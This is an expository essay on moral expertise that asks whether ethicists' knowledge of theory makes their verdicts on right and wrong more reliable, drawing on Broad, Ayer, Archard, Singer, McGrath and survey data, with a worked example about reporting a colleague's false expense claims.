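# Expertise in ethical theory and expertise in knowing what is right

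## What an ethics expert might be an expert in

Moral expertise is superior knowledge or skill in matters of right and wrong. Plato already asked in his dialogues whether an expert in anything has a body of theory or the ability to do something well. In ethics the question now matters in practice, because governments, hospitals and firms take advice from ethicists, and developers use AI systems in situations that demand moral judgement. Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries for *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* (2022), and the great majority said that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps a person acquire it. They differed over what it consists of. According to *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* (Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, 2024), almost 40% credited philosophers with superior skill in analysing moral matters, while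 almost 50% credited them with both that skill and better knowledge of what is right on particular occasions. These two groups disagree about whether a person who analyses moral questions well can therefore be expected to answer them well.

### Theory, verdicts and conduct

**Theoretical expertise** is superior knowledge of ethical theories, arguments, concepts and literature, with skill in analysing them. A lecturer with this expertise might be able to explain four rival accounts of why promises bind and the problems with each. Yet she may be no better than anyone else at judging whether to forgive a debt or dismiss an assistant, and she may be careless about her own promises.

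A **moral verdict** is a judgment that a particular act or policy is right, wrong, permitted or required. Someone has **verdict expertise** if they are markedly more reliable than most people at reaching correct moral verdicts. For example, a bus driver with this expertise may never have read a philosophy book, but when his family calls him about a quarrel over a will, he gets such things right far more often than they do. He doesn't always act on his verdicts, though, and doesn't visit his mother even though he knows he ought to.

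**Moral conduct** is how well someone acts, which may differ from how well they judge or analyse. A neighbour of the family keeps her word and looks after people out of habits she acquired as a child, but when she faces a dilemma outside her routine, she repeats whatever she heard last. Bina and colleagues discuss a more gifted person, Julie, a character they borrow from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa. Julie does the right thing in any situation because she responds to what matters in it, and when pressed for a reason, she shrugs and says that it is just the right thing to do. She must be judging well in some sense, at least about her own affairs, but she has no theory and cannot explain herself.

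Julia Driver makes a similar distinction between expert judges, practitioners and analysts, as Cholbi (2018) recounts in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*. Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), also distinguishes ethical practice from "ethical theorizing" and puts practice first.

A person can also reach a correct verdict in the wrong way. An employee who reports every irregularity because the handbook requires it will often be right, and so will one who reports a rival because she wants his job. **Moral competence** is producing morally appropriate outputs because of the morally relevant considerations. The term comes up most in work on AI, where *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) contrasts it with moral performance, the mere production of acceptable outputs. A long run of correct verdicts is good evidence of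 performance but weaker evidence of competence, since an employee who just follows the handbook may go wrong in the first case its writers did not foresee.

### A friend's false expenses

Nadia is covering for an office manager on leave when she sees in the ledger that her friend Tom has claimed for about forty taxi journeys he seems never to have taken. Deciding whether to report him involves several tasks, and a degree in ethics is more relevant to some than to others.

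| Task | What it involves for Nadia | Does an ethics degree train it? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the facts | Whether the journeys took place; whether Tom's manager told him to claim them in place of unpaid overtime | No |
| Noticing what matters | That Priya, a temp, processed the claims and may take the blame if they surface later | Disputed |
| Clarifying concepts | Whether keeping quiet amounts to covering up; what loyalty to a friend includes | Plainly |
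| Knowing the arguments | The case for and against special duties to friends; whether "everyone does it" excuses anything | Plainly |
| Weighing | How much the friendship counts against Priya's job and the firm's money | Disputed |
| Reaching a verdict | Report him, say nothing, or give him until Friday to own up | Disputed |

Facts from outside ethics can decide a moral question. Bina and colleagues quote an example: Senator Barney accepts bribes; anyone accepting bribes should be punished; so Senator Barney should be punished. The first premise is a factual claim, and if it is false, the moral conclusion loses its support. Similarly, if Tom's manager approved the claims, Nadia may have found a badly run payroll rather than fraud by Tom. An auditor would find this out faster than a philosopher would. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) adds that such factual knowledge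 varies from field to field and that few people have time to master many fields. Much moral expertise, if there is any, will therefore be **domain-specific expertise**, limited to one field of moral questions, such as medical ethics. Cholbi's examples are the morality of war and of corporate accounting. Someone who gives excellent advice on false invoices may be no better than average at advising on how to treat an ageing parent.

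Priya is the hardest part of the case to notice. **Moral sensitivity** is the ability to notice which facts of a situation matter morally when nobody has pointed them out, and it is unclear how much seminar teaching exercises it. A textbook case leaves out most irrelevant facts, so if a temp appears in it, the student knows to think about the temp. Nadia, by contrast, has a ledger with several hundred lines. Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, make this complaint about the ready-made scenarios in tests of AI systems, and it seems to apply to the classroom as well. But a student who has read a lot about exploitation might look for someone like Priya in any story. We can't settle which effect is larger just by thinking about it.

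An ethics degree mainly teaches students to work with concepts and arguments. Mintz-Woo holds that philosophers' superior knowledge of moral theories should not be controversial. He also thinks that philosophers get more explicit and careful training in drawing valid inferences than people in most other disciplines, though he grants that some would contest this.

Serious disagreement begins over whether training in ethics makes people better at weighing considerations. Tom's friendship with Nadia is a good reason for her not to report him, and his taking money under false pretences is a reason to report him, but neither alone settles what she should do. An **all-things-considered verdict** is one that a person reaches after weighing every relevant consideration, and somebody can be very good at listing considerations but poor at weighing them. Optimists about training say it teaches people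 to test their weightings, for example by asking whether Nadia would hesitate if she disliked Tom. Pessimists answer that the major theories assign different weights, and that studying all of them does not show a student which to use.

Two recent lists of the parts of moral reasoning, both drawn up for judging AI systems, are similar, and neither includes knowing the ethics literature. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) lists four parts: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing these, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. Kilov and colleagues list five, including recognising when information is missing, which Nadia should do before she accuses anybody.

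Nadia might also mistake the staff's opinion for an answer. Suppose the whole office regards padded taxi claims as a perk. A sociologist could establish this with a questionnaire, but that would show only what the staff believe to be right, not whether they are correct. Cholbi likewise distinguishes moral expertise, which is knowledge of which moral claims are true, from knowledge of which claims people accept and why. Similarly, the survey of philosophers shows that about half of them believe philosophers know better what is right, but it does not establish whether they do.

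### From "ethics expert" to "knows what is right"

Suppose Nadia takes her problem to the lecturer, on the following grounds:

1. She is an expert in ethics.
2. Experts deserve deference on questions in their field.
3. What is right is a question in ethics.
4. So she deserves deference on what is right.

**Deference** is accepting a verdict because a particular source gave it, without judging the reasons oneself. The philosopher Sarah McGrath illustrated the general idea in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, with the example of a visitor who asks the way to the stadium and simply believes the answer.

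Each premise looks true on its own, but the conclusion does not follow, because "ethics" changes meaning between line 1 and line 3. In line 1 it means an academic subject, the body of theory and argument in which the lecturer has a doctorate, and in line 3 it means right and wrong themselves. If the word means the academic subject throughout, line 3 is false, because the literature contains arguments that bear on cases like Tom's but no settled answer that she could have learned there. If it means right and wrong, line 3 is true, but line 1 then amounts to the claim that she has verdict expertise, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

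The **transfer claim**, that theoretical expertise makes a person's moral verdicts more accurate, would repair the argument. It may well be true, but it needs support of its own, which a doctorate does not supply. The improvement must also be large enough. Someone who began with poor judgement may have improved through study only to the average. For the lecturer to have verdict expertise, her studies must have made her judgement markedly better than that of most people, including those who developed theirs in other ways, such as by managing staff for twenty years.

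On Cholbi's account, experts are people whose testimony in their field ought to be trusted. This makes line 2 true more or less by definition, but it moves the difficulty to line 1 without reducing it, because nobody may call the lecturer an expert until they have shown that her verdicts deserve trust.

It is also not obvious that reliability would be enough to justify deference. McGrath describes a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but has become a vegetarian because his wife told him it is immoral. This seems odd, whereas it would not seem odd for him to turn left at a junction because she has the better sense of direction. McGrath calls moral deference pure when the other person has no extra factual information and no clearer head, only (supposedly) better moral judgement. Much of what looks like moral deference is impure. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*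 gives the example of John, who already believes that he should give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar, and asks a friend in the non-profit sector which one that is. He defers to her about charities. Nadia could likewise take an auditor's word about the taxis without deferring to anyone about right and wrong.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "authority". Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, say that conflating expertise with authority is one of the things that have held the debate back. The firm's compliance officer has the power to decide what happens to Tom, and Nadia may be obliged to accept the decision, but this does not show how often the officer is right. Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, distinguishes this "governance authority" from "content authority", which a person has when others are justified in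 believing a claim because that person made it. He argues that ethics committees have governance authority and get it from their legal and institutional position.

### The opposite error

No one has shown that ethicists are better than other people at telling right from wrong, and the same ambiguity can mislead people into concluding from this that ethicists have nothing to contribute. Mintz-Woo finds a version of this inference in Kai Nielsen, who wrote in 1987 that a lawyer, a novelist or a historian could about as easily acquire any technique or knowledge that helps philosophers with moral problems.

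Nielsen is right that careful thinking is not the property of one profession. His conclusion still goes too far, and Mintz-Woo's way of showing this is to borrow the logician's distinction between valid and sound arguments. A valid argument is one whose conclusion follows from its premises; a sound argument is valid and has true premises as well. What he calls a Strong Moral Expert knows the correct moral position and reasons soundly from it to true conclusions. A Weak Moral Expert knows the positions that philosophers take seriously, and can work out what follows from each without knowing which is correct. Weak expertise is close to theoretical expertise, and strong expertise implies verdict expertise. (Other writers have marked the same contrast with "ethical" and "moral", or "narrow" and "broad", which has not helped.)

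The lecturer could help Nadia a good deal with weak expertise alone. She could point out that refusing to lie for Tom and reporting him unprompted are different acts, and that an argument for the first does not justify the second. She could show that if "everyone does it" excuses Tom, it also excuses the director who pads his bonus. Nadia would then weigh the matter herself, without deferring to anyone, and would be less likely to decide it on a bad argument. Besides, the error began with the observation that nobody has shown ethicists to have verdict expertise, which does not show that they lack it.

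### Why the sciences seldom face this question

In any field, someone can know the theory well and still judge particular cases badly. A person might know the physics of the atmosphere thoroughly and forecast badly. This causes little trouble in meteorology, because anyone can compare a month of forecasts with the month's weather. In McGrath's other example, two cobblers may hold different theories of shoemaking, but a customer can judge them by their shoes. There are no comparable results by which to judge Peter Singer, a utilitarian who gives suffering the central place, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian. To decide which of them is right about a case, one has to use one's own moral judgement, which is not an independent check.

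Bina and colleagues argue that moral experts are hard to identify because people disagree about the ends of moral action. Track records, qualifications, reputation and consensus among experts all help to pick out a good architect, but they depend on agreement about what counts as success. Some philosophers also doubt that there are correct moral answers for anyone to be an expert about. Cholbi notes that nearly everyone already knows there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring others and in favour of keeping promises, so a moral expert has to know appreciably more than that, whereas an expert chemist only has to know more than people who mostly know no chemistry.

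McGrath regards the difference from the sciences as one of degree. Unrest in a society is some evidence that it is unjust. If two friends have often disagreed about moral questions, and one has usually come round to the other's view on reflection, she has a reason to trust the other where they still disagree. But this check is only as good as her own later judgement. Pierson raised this difficulty with McGrath in the interview, saying that although a person with no sense of direction can still find out who has one, a person with bad moral judgement will tend to pick out as experts the people who share it.

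## The view that philosophers know ethics without knowing better what is right

One view is that ethicists have theoretical expertise but not verdict expertise. On this view, they know their subject, but this does not make them better than other people at telling right from wrong. The view's defenders generally do not think poorly of moral philosophy. Several spent their careers on it, and their case depends on what they took that work to consist of.

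### Broad on special information

C. D. Broad, who taught moral philosophy at Cambridge, stated this view in April 1940, when tribunals across England were deciding which men could be exempted from military service on grounds of conscience. In *Conscience and Conscientious Action* (1940), he wrote that moral philosophers have "no special information" about right and wrong that the general public lacks, and that it is not their job to tell people what they ought to do. He thought their job was to analyse moral concepts and beliefs, clear up confusions in them, and see whether they fit together into a coherent system.

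Broad does not defend this view at length, but the rest of his paper supplies most of an argument for it. Deciding what one ought to do takes both factual and ethical knowledge. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible has to forecast remote consequences, and may need advanced technical knowledge to do so, but of physics, psychology, economics or politics rather than ethics. Someone who wonders whether to keep a promise usually has the facts already, and still has to see that a promise creates an obligation and estimate how urgent that obligation is compared with others. Broad thinks that practically every sane adult has a conscience, whatever ethical theory they hold, if any. He also sees "not the faintest reason" to believe that anyone knows by intuition which course is least wrong in a complex case. If ordinary people can recognise the obligations, and nobody has special insight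 into how they rank in hard cases, philosophers have little left to know better than other people. Broad adds that a wise man will give very great weight to what most of his society, or most of the human race, believes, but he does not recommend giving such weight to the opinions of philosophers.

Broad's argument does not require a position on whether moral judgements can be true, a question he expressly sets aside. But it has a gap, because a person with no special information may still make better use of the information that everybody has, as the stronger of two chess players does with the same board.

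In his own paper, Broad counted an act as fully conscientious only if the agent's wish to do what is right was enough to move him and his other motives alone were not. To apply this to a man who refuses to fight, a tribunal would have to know what he would have done without some of his motives. Broad thought that a man can seldom be sure of this about himself and that it must be almost impossible to judge in someone else. The tribunals therefore had a task that nobody could perform, which he called a strong ground against setting them up at all. Singer (2015) points out in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* that this comes very close to telling the government what it ought to do. Broad could answer that he had supplied one consideration and left Parliament to weigh it against the others he acknowledged, but his conceptual analysis had still changed what Parliament had to weigh.

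Singer also quotes a blunter remark from one of Broad's earlier books, that ethical theory can no more teach us to act rightly than the mathematics of a golf ball's flight can teach us to play golf. The comparison is persuasive about acting rightly but less so about judging what is right, since someone who knows the mathematics might well be better than the golfer at judging where a ball will land.

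### What Ayer's argument depends on

A. J. Ayer gave the best-known statement of this view in a 1949 essay, which Singer quotes at length. Ayer called it "silly, as well as presumptuous" for any type of philosopher to pose as the champion of virtue. He thought many people find moral philosophy unsatisfying partly because "they mistakenly look to the moral philosopher for guidance". Some of his several reasons for this view hold up much better than others.

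In his famous account of moral language in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer held that the sentence "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money. The word "wrongly" merely expresses the speaker's disapproval, as a tone of horror would. On this theory, called emotivism, moral judgements are neither true nor false, so there are no correct verdicts for anyone to reach reliably.

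This argument proves more than the view needs. If it is sound, nobody has verdict expertise, including lecturers in ethics, bus drivers and people known for good judgement. Someone who believes that some people judge better than others, and doubts only that philosophers are among them, cannot use it. Ayer also did not think that one moral judgement was as good as another. *Mr. Ayer Thinks Again* (1954), The Spectator's review of his collected essays, remarked that he was at pains to deny it. For Ayer, to prefer one moral judgement to another is to make a further moral judgement, and no analysis of language can do that for anyone.

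Ayer's theory leaves theoretical experts some useful work. He accepted that people can argue about the facts of a case and about consistency. If a man disapproves of all acts of a certain type, somebody can show him that the act he is about to commit belongs to that type. But Ayer thought nobody could argue him out of his basic principles. Mintz-Woo's Weak Moral Expert could do the work Ayer describes without believing in moral truth.

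Ayer's 1949 essay contains another argument, which does not mention attitudes and would apply even if emotivism were false and there were correct moral verdicts. He says that all moral theories, whether intuitionist, objectivist or emotive, are neutral about conduct because they only analyse what people are doing when they make moral judgements. He calls this field meta-ethics and distinguishes it from "ethics proper". He accepts that philosophers have moral standards, but says these cannot follow logically from their philosophy.

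This argument survives the loss of emotivism, but it depends on a very narrow definition of the subject. Nuffield Foundation's *Philosophy in Public Life* (2025) describes how philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s took the careful analysis of language to be their proper function, and under that definition Ayer may be right. A present-day ethics course, however, also covers theories of what makes acts right, and those are not neutral. A utilitarian who learns that breaking a promise would do more good than keeping it must conclude that she ought to break it. Besides, what follows logically from a theory is one matter, and what studying it does to the student is another. No grammar book tells anyone what to write, yet people who study grammar may write better for it. The transfer claim is a claim of this causal sort, so Ayer's logical point does not touch it. (Singer had already replied to both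 men in a short article of 1972, *Moral Experts*, arguing that training in moral concepts and argument does give philosophers an advantage.)

Bertrand Russell held a view of moral language similar to Ayer's, but he still moralised. He wrote popular books on social justice and sexual morality and urged academics to protest against nuclear weapons. Singer recounts that Russell thought of this as rousing certain desires in other people, compared it to preaching, and did not regard any of it as philosophy. According to the Nuffield Foundation's account, Ayer became the first president of the Society for Applied Philosophy, though mainly because he was famous.

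Ayer directed his most durable argument at intuitionists, who believe that there are moral truths and that we grasp them directly. He objected that what seems certain to one person seems doubtful or false to another, so an appeal to intuition is worthless as a test unless there is some criterion for deciding between conflicting intuitions. A moralist may insist that he knows he is right, but his opponents may "know" it equally well. Ayer used this argument in making his case for emotivism, but one can accept it without becoming an emotivist and believe that some moral judgements are correct, though we have no agreed means of telling which.

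### Archard and the shared starting point

David Archard reached a conclusion close to Broad's by looking at how moral philosophers now build their theories. The argument of Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral philosophers regard even a developed moral theory as anchored, in the end, in common-sense morality.
2. Common-sense morality is the set of basic precepts that ordinary people already command and live by.
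3. So philosophers' theories rest on moral knowledge that ordinary people share.
4. So philosophers do not know better than ordinary people what is right.

The first line of argument starts from how philosophers test ethical theories. If a theory implies that a sheriff may hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, most philosophers count this against the theory because they, like everyone else, think it wrong to hang innocent men.

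Archard rejects four arguments for scepticism about moral expertise other than his own: that moral philosophers disagree too deeply, that nobody has a clear means of identifying moral experts, that there can be no expertise without objectivity, and that ordinary people don't follow moral experts' advice anyway. This makes his position harder to refute than Ayer's, because he can grant that there are objective moral truths and still deny that philosophers are especially well placed to know them.

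Gordon (2014), in *Moral philosophers are moral experts! A reply to David Archard*, rejects the argument from common-sense morality. The argument's last step is the most open to attack, because people can share a starting point without getting equally far from it. Anyone can grasp the axioms of school geometry, but few people could prove from them that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, and a geometer knows many theorems that the rest of us do not. Archard himself accepts something similar when he allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise, in that they alone can fully develop a set of moral judgements.

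But ethics differs from geometry in a way that supports Archard's view. We accept a surprising theorem because we are surer of the axioms than of the intuition it contradicts, whereas when a moral philosopher derives a surprising verdict, we may decide that a premise was false. For example, the traditional doctrine of the sanctity of life gives every human life equal worth whatever its quality, yet its adherents allow doctors to withdraw a respirator from a patient who has irreversibly lost consciousness. Singer argues that this permission rests on a hidden judgement about quality of life, which the doctrine forbids. As he says himself, though, a person can escape his conclusion by dropping a premise, in this case by insisting that the respirator stay on. If Singer is right, he has shown that two beliefs conflict, but his readers must still judge for themselves which is more plausible, and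 his training may give him no advantage in that judgement.

So Archard's argument does not show that philosophers' verdicts are no better than other people's. Somebody who has removed twenty contradictions from her beliefs has at least had twenty chances to correct a mistake. But anyone who claims that philosophers have expertise in moral verdicts has to show that they resolve contradictions better, as well as finding more of them. Even if they do, Archard thinks that autonomy and democracy give philosophers reason not to want other people to defer to them.

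Davis (2017), in *How Applied Should Applied Ethics Be?*, lists Archard's and Gordon's papers as two parts of a four-part exchange in *Bioethics*. Another contributor, Christopher Cowley, was replying to Bernward Gesang, who had argued, with qualifications, that philosophers are moral experts because ethical theory informs their justifications. Cowley denies that moral expertise exists. He says a philosopher may well be useful on an ethics committee, but as a concerned and educated citizen. He thinks wisdom is the more interesting quality to look for, that philosophers have no monopoly on it, and that studying philosophy may even hinder it.

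Davis argues differently for a compatible conclusion, that experts in academic ethics should not set themselves up as moral advisers on the strength of that expertise alone. He compares the philosopher to the man in Plato's allegory who returns from the sunlight to the cave, where there are things to learn that are not philosophy, such as know-how, sensitivity to context and judgement.

Replacing "expertise" with "wisdom" changes less than it may seem to. If wise people have verdict expertise, the committee is still looking for verdict expertise, and if they do not, it is unclear why the committee should want them. Cowley's objection is better read as a claim that the committee should look among people with experience and character rather than people with doctorates. Identifying wise people would still be difficult in practice, since no certificate shows who is wise either.

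### The checking problem

The lecturer's knowledge of the literature is fairly easy to check. An examiner can ask her to set out Kant's argument against lying promises and the standard objections to it, and other philosophers will largely agree on how well she did. They will not mark her on whether she thinks lying promises are wrong. Singer mentions that he and his colleagues do not grade student essays by whether they agree with them. This is surely good practice, but it means that a first-class degree in ethics is direct evidence only of theoretical expertise, because the examiners deliberately avoided assessing whether the student knows what is right.

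Suppose someone tested how well people know what is right, using two hundred moral cases and a mark scheme. Ethicists would probably do well if ethicists wrote the mark scheme, and a bus driver would do well if his relatives wrote it. Either way, the test would measure agreement with whoever wrote the mark scheme, and finding out how good their judgment is would require another test. Szabados (1978), in *On 'Moral Expertise'*, quotes but disagrees with a similar remark by Renford Bambrough, that appealing to experts turns a moral dispute into an "equally unsettleable dispute" about who the experts are.

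Sarah McGrath has done much to separate the problem of identifying moral experts from doubts about moral truth. Sophie Gibert, introducing her in biounethical's *Are there moral experts*, said McGrath holds that moral expertise is in principle no more problematic than expertise in other fields, but that moral experts are especially hard to identify. Defenders of moral philosophy can accept that difficulty. Mintz-Woo writes that even if one group did arrive at the right moral beliefs more often, there is no generally reliable way to find out which group. A defender of philosophers' expertise on Oxford University Press's blog likewise concedes that authority in practical ethics differs from authority on a chemical compound, "not least" in how one can test it.

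Almassi (2019), in *Skepticism and Pluralism on Ethics Expertise*, distinguishes three doubts that people often confuse: that ethics expertise does not exist, that we cannot know who has it, and that we should not treat anyone as having it. The checking problem directly supports only the second. The lecturer might be the best judge of moral questions in the country and still be unable to prove it. That possibility does not much help Nadia, who has to decide whether to take the lecturer's word about reporting her friend.

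Without a direct test, we might look for an indirect one. The obvious candidate is consistency, because at least one of two contradictory verdicts must be false. Suppose that someone judges a hundred pairs of cases, where the two cases in each pair differ only in a detail that does not matter, and that he contradicts himself on twenty pairs. At least twenty of his two hundred verdicts are wrong, so his accuracy is at most 90%. But perfect consistency does not guarantee any level of accuracy. A slave owner who applied the same rules to every slave, without favour, could have been wrong every time. Setting up the test also requires deciding which details do not matter, which is often itself a moral question.

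A related test is whether a person's moral judgements are free from irrelevant influences. According to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of the experimental literature, we want our moral judgements to respond only to factors that we would endorse as morally relevant. The review finds some evidence, though not strong, that people's judgements also vary with the order in which they read a set of dilemmas, or with disgust unrelated to the case. Experimenters have looked for resistance to such influences in philosophers as well as in the public. Someone who resists them avoids one source of error, but may still judge wrongly for other reasons. For example, a magistrate who passes the same sentences before lunch as after it is not affected by hunger, but all her sentences may still be too harsh.

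Peers can also endorse a person's judgement. In *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, Andow (2015) argues against the sceptic Jesper Ryberg that philosophers get enough feedback on their intuitions for us to expect those intuitions to be better than a novice's. Colleagues do catch missed distinctions, counterexamples, and premises that people outside the author's department would reject, so their endorsement is good evidence that an argument has no elementary faults. But it is evidence that the conclusion is true only if the colleagues are themselves reliable, which is the question at issue. If they share a blind spot, perhaps because they had the same teachers, they will endorse one another's mistakes.

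A person looking for advice could still sensibly use these tests to narrow the list of advisers, since anyone who fails all three is unlikely to advise well. But the tests are not enough to decide whose advice to take, because a careful utilitarian and a careful Kantian may both pass and then give opposite advice.

### The limit that disagreement sets

Although we cannot tell who is right, we can sometimes tell how many people must be wrong. Suppose everyone in a group answers a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, and a share *p* gives the majority answer. The group's accuracy, meaning the share of its members who are right, is *p* if the majority is right and 1 − *p* if it is wrong. Since *p* is at least a half, accuracy cannot be higher than *p*. If the group splits 60/40, for example, either 60% or 40% of its members are right. Over several questions, the group's average accuracy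 cannot be higher than the average of the majority shares. A group that splits 60/40, 70/30 and 80/20 can average at most 70%, and only if the majority is right on all three questions.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers for their views on a hundred questions. On whether it is permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances, about 48% accepted or leaned towards yes and about 45% towards no. Among those who took a side, the split is roughly 52 to 48, so whichever answer is correct, philosophers are about as accurate on this question as a coin toss. They agreed far more about the trolley problem, in which one can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. About 63% would turn it and 13% would not, so about 83% of those who took a side are right if the majority is right, and only 17%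 if it is wrong. Greater agreement raises the highest possible accuracy and lowers the lowest by the same amount, so a consensus would not show that philosophers had got it right.

The respondents came from every branch of philosophy, and specialists in ethics may divide differently. But the figures count against the strong claim that one can ask any philosopher a contested moral question and expect a correct answer. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, mentions 75% as a level of reliability that someone might require of an expert, though he doubts that figure. Philosophers as a group fall short of that level on eating meat, whichever answer is correct.

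Weaker claims could still be true, because some members of a group can be more accurate than its average. Suppose that a group splits 60/40 on each of a long series of questions and that the majority is always right. A quarter of its members could be right 90% of the time if the other three quarters did no better than chance, since a quarter of 90 plus three quarters of 50 is 60. Such a group could include many moral experts, although its members would not agree on who they were.

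The limit also leaves open how philosophers compare with other people. Suppose 90% of the public think it permissible to eat meat. If it is permissible, 90% of the public and 52% of philosophers are right. If it is not, 10% of the public and 48% of philosophers are right. The percentages alone therefore don't show which group judges better, because that depends on whether eating meat is permissible.

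Surveys of philosophers leave out questions with obvious answers, such as whether one may torture a child for fun. Judging philosophers' accuracy by these surveys is therefore unfair, as it would be to judge a hospital's accuracy by only the few diagnoses its consultants dispute. But opposing torture doesn't show that philosophers are experts, since nearly everyone else opposes it too. If they have verdict expertise, it should show on questions that they mostly agree about and other people mostly get wrong. There may be many such questions, but counting them requires knowing which side is wrong, which is the checking problem again.

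McGrath has used disagreement to raise a doubt about individuals as well as groups. Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?* explains that her argument assumes that we should give equal weight to our own opinions and those of people who are as clever and well informed as we are, and that we have no independent way to identify moral experts. A philosopher who thinks it wrong to eat meat knows that about as many of her colleagues disagree with her as agree. If she has no reason, apart from the dispute itself, to think them more likely to be mistaken than she is, it is hard to see how she can claim to know that she is right. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, replies that this does not hold for every controversy, and argues that people who favour marriage equality and gender equality can now reasonably deny that their opponents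 are equally likely to be right. If so, the checking problem is less severe on some questions than on others, and a philosopher might have good grounds for confidence about equal marriage but not about trolley problems.

Participants on both sides of the debate, including Archard, have nevertheless rejected the argument that disagreement alone shows that philosophers are not moral experts. Cross (2015) defends a version of this argument in *Moral Philosophy, Moral Expertise, and the Argument from Disagreement*. Prabhpal Singh argues that even long-standing disagreement among expert moral philosophers is no problem for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts.

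The argument is most plausible when applied to deference. Suppose Nadia consults two lecturers with equally good degrees and publications. One tells her to report Tom, and the other tells her to give him until Friday. At least one is wrong, and their credentials don't show her which. One may be a moral expert and the other a fool, or both may have middling judgement, but either way she has no reason to accept one verdict just because that lecturer gave it. She can still ask both for their reasons, and if one points out that Priya could lose her job by Friday, Nadia can see for herself that this matters.

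## The view that knowing ethical theory makes moral verdicts more reliable

Defenders of this view argue that some moral questions are hard, and that people usually get better at hard questions by studying them. Few people study moral questions for as long as moral philosophers do, so it would be surprising if their verdicts were no more reliable than anyone else's. Defenders disagree about how study improves moral verdicts and how large an improvement to expect.

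### Singer on thinking a question out

In his 1972 reply to Broad and Ayer, Singer also addressed an argument he found more plausible, from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle held that knowing the difference between right and wrong involves caring about it, and so is not really a case of knowing. He argued that a person can stop caring about the difference but cannot forget it the way he might forget a date. Ryle concluded that the honest man is not "even a bit of an expert at anything".

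Singer replied in *Moral Experts* that Ryle had picked an easy virtue, since being honest is often simple for anyone who cares to be. But if a wealthy man overpays someone who could give the extra money to famine relief, honesty clashes with charity, and a person who cares about both may not know what to do. Many well-meaning people in history have been badly mistaken. A good person could manage without thinking only in a society whose moral code was perfect and undisputed.

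Singer used the question of whether it is right to eat meat to illustrate the thinking that a moral verdict requires. One needs to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, how a vegetarian diet affects human health, and whether giving up meat would increase or reduce the world's food supply. One must then select the relevant facts, combine them with a basic moral position, and allow for the bias that comes from liking meat. He concluded that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time, should reach "a soundly based conclusion more often" than someone who lacks these things.

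A soundly based decision can still be wrong. Singer seems to have noticed this, since he wrote that the facts about meat would improve his chance of reaching "the right decision, or at least a soundly based decision". In most fields the difference is small, because sound methods have a record of getting things right. In ethics such a record is hard to establish, because it is hard to check whether verdicts are correct. The view that knowing ethical theory makes moral verdicts more reliable therefore needs some other reason to think that soundly based verdicts are usually true.

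In *Ethics and Experts*, Noble (1982), a practising lawyer with philosophical training, attacked philosophers' dominance of applied ethics and charged that they had played down moral wisdom in favour of technical expertise. In the same exchange, Singer (1982), in *Ethics and Experts. 1. How do we decide?*, credited philosophers with four advantages, as summarised by Lohmar: they are better at understanding and evaluating the logic of arguments, have a clearer grasp of moral concepts, know more about moral theories and their implications, and spend much more time thinking about moral questions.

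All four might help with the overpayment. A person with some logic will see that "I may give it away" does not follow from "he won't miss it". Someone who is clear about concepts will ask whether keeping quiet is a form of deception. Someone who knows the theories will realise that a theory which permits her to give the money to famine relief may also permit her to overcharge the man on purpose. And a philosopher can think about the question for a month, whereas a shopkeeper has to decide before the customer leaves.

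Mintz-Woo objects to Singer's counting time to think as part of moral expertise. If two people reach the same conclusions from the same starting points, the slower one is not the greater expert. Expert cooks and chess players are faster than beginners. He thinks Singer has confused something that commonly helps people acquire knowledge with a condition for having it. This seems right about what expertise is, but Singer needs only the weaker point that people make fewer mistakes when they have longer to think, which is also true of chess players. A bigger problem for Singer is that having time to think is separate from knowing ethical theory. If a bus driver on a year's paid leave would improve as much as a philosopher, then what the philosopher has read does little to improve her verdicts.

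Looking back in 2015, Singer withdrew part of his complaint against Broad, whom he had quoted without knowing much about him. Broad did allow philosophers to test whether moral beliefs form a coherent system, and Singer argued that nobody can do this and stay neutral. When the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick tested common-sense morality in this way, he decided that it needed utilitarianism to support it. Singer's own best-known argument has the same form. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond in order to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they do not condemn those who fail to save distant children at a comparable cost. (He admitted in the lecture that estimates of that cost had risen since he first wrote about it.)

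In the lecture as delivered, Singer stated the view fairly modestly. He said he had written the 1972 article to convey that philosophers have "some kind of expertise" to contribute to public debates. At the end he went further, saying that Ayer had been exactly wrong to call it a mistake to look to moral philosophers for guidance. He mostly gave evidence of influence, such as readers who stopped eating meat and graduates who chose careers that would let them give more away. This shows that moral arguments can change how people live, but it shows that they improve people's verdicts only if the changes were for the better. A reader who disagrees with Singer about animals will not accept that they were.

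### Being right for the right reasons

Gesang (2010), in *Are Moral Philosophers Moral Experts?*, sets a stricter standard for moral expertise than Singer does and makes a weaker claim about philosophers. He calls people moral experts if their moral judgements are correct with high probability and for the right reasons. The second requirement rules out the employee who is usually right because he follows the handbook. Whether it also rules out Julie, who does the right thing but can't explain why, depends on whether an expert must be able to state her reasons or only respond to them.

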